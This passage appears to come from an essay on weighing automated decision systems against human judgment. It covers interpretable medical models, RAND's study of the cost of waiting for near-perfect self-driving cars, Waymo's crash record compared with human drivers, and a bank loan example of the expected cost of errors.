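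Other philosophers reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the output well. A doctor who can't see why a model recommends a treatment may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so patients might do better with a less accurate model that she understands. The experiments on explanations offer little support for this, since seeing a model's workings often didn't help people catch its mistakes. The best way to find out would be to run trials of doctors working with each model, and London already proposes such trials. Doctors may not have to choose between accuracy and readability when the data are tables of named facts, because Rudin found that readable models often lose no accuracy there.

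### Kalra and Groves on waiting for better cars

In RAND's 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 scenarios of how quickly the cars might spread and improve.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* summarises findings that introducing autonomous cars early could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Over the longer period, early introduction saved more lives than waiting in every combination of conditions tested. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra describes waiting for flawless cars as a clear case of the perfect being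 the enemy of the good.

Automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers save few lives at first. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If such cars had driven a tenth of the miles, they would have prevented roughly 350 of those deaths. Wider adoption saves more lives, as does putting the cars on the road early, because they then improve sooner.

Kalra and Groves's conclusion holds only if the public tolerates early self-driving cars long enough for them to improve. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. If mediocre cars provoke a long ban, releasing them early could lead to more deaths.

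Regulators also couldn't verify a 10% reduction in deaths before allowing the cars on the road. Showing it with 95% confidence would take roughly 22 billion miles of driving, about 80 times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. This counts against the 10% rule as a practical test, but it also supports Kalra and Groves's wider point, because a government that insisted on such proof first would in effect ban the cars.

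Their complaint about double standards is still current. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

### Catastrophe, contestability and responsibility

Expected loss is the same for a thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people. Many people consider the accident worse because it can destroy a community that would have recovered from scattered losses. An assessor could account for this by raising the harm of each event to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.2, the accident counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

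The right exponent cannot be measured, and a high one could have odd results, such as favouring driving over flying because a plane crash kills many people at once, even though flying is much safer per mile. The case for giving large losses extra weight is strongest when nobody could recover from the loss. For example, a bank that fails in its third year does not benefit from a low average loss over a hundred years.

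The formula can partly represent contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge decisions about them, as a higher detection rate. A refused applicant knows her own salary and has a strong motive to check the figure the system used. If applicants who could read B's rules got nine in ten of its uncaught errors corrected, about 760 would remain, slightly fewer than A's 830. This works only for wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone appeals against a loan they should not have received.

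Some people value a right to reasons even when it corrects no errors. They think that treating an applicant with respect includes telling her why the bank refused her a loan. London would reply that people's explanations are often after-the-fact rationalisations. That weakens the contrast between people and machines, but a loan officer's stated reason at least gives the applicant something to dispute.

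Responsibility is easier to separate from understanding. The law can make a bank pay for wrongful refusals even if nobody knows how its model works. Naming an employee as the responsible overseer does much less if she can neither foresee the errors nor stop them. Gaube and colleagues warn about this illusion of control. People who give extra weight to responsibility therefore have a good reason to ask who pays for A's errors, but a weaker reason to prefer B.

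### Waymo's crash record

The public can judge the automated driving system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by its record. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed crash comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Its human benchmarks are based on police-reported crashes and the number of miles people drove, and it divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with reported injuries also fell significantly, according to Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

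Waymo produced that comparison itself, so a newer preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Robotaxi operators had to report even slight contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers read the operators' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported.

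| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |

The first row is based on 64 Waymo crashes, and the interval for the difference puts Waymo's crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though Waymo had driven little there.

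Teoh and colleagues may have undercounted Waymo's crashes, although they consider their count conservative. They classed only 159 of the 736 incidents they assessed across all operators as possibly reportable, but police were involved in roughly 180. Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would still leave it about 65% below the human rate, so the main result holds.

The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the baseline also includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from newer equipment. The roads may also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less,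 compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage data to adjust for this.

Injury figures for driverless cars are lower partly because many of the cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle. Jang compared more serious crashes across several operators and found that at least one person was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty vehicles therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving.

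The preprint covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human rate, the cars would have been in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown to 271.3 million, and Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That is strong evidence of fewer severe crashes, but the figure doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

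The mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation required, but those miles had to be free of deaths. In September 2025, according to the Phoenix report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The Waymo car did not hit the motorcyclist, but a human baseline that counts every fatal crash a driver is involved in includes such cases, so a fair comparison must include this one.

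Robotaxis could also add traffic. At Waymo's measured crash rate, total crashes would rise if its cars drove more than about 3.1 miles for every human mile they replaced. That would take a lot of empty driving or many new trips, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of exposing fewer people to injury. IIHS president David Harkey warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae.

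### What an assessor needs to know

Before preferring either system, an assessor should find out:

- how many decisions each system will make, what would otherwise happen in those cases, and how much review will continue once people trust the system
- each system's error rate on cases like those it will meet in use, with the margin of error and separate figures for the groups most likely to be affected
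- the cost of the worst plausible errors as well as the average one
- how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they challenge, measured with planted errors where possible
- how many copies share the same flaws, and how quickly the operator can stop them all
- who could profit from making the system fail, and whether they can practise on it
- who can challenge a decision, and who pays when it is wrong.

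The bank in the example gains much more from finding out how much a single error can cost than from measuring how many of A's errors its officers catch. A leaves fewer errors than B even if the officers catch none, but ten disasters in a million decisions were enough to reverse the result.

The bank can also limit that cost without understanding A any better. If officers decided every loan above £300,000 themselves, the ten fraudulent loans could cost at most £3 million instead of £10 million. A's uncaught errors would then cost about £3.8 million in total, half as much as B's.
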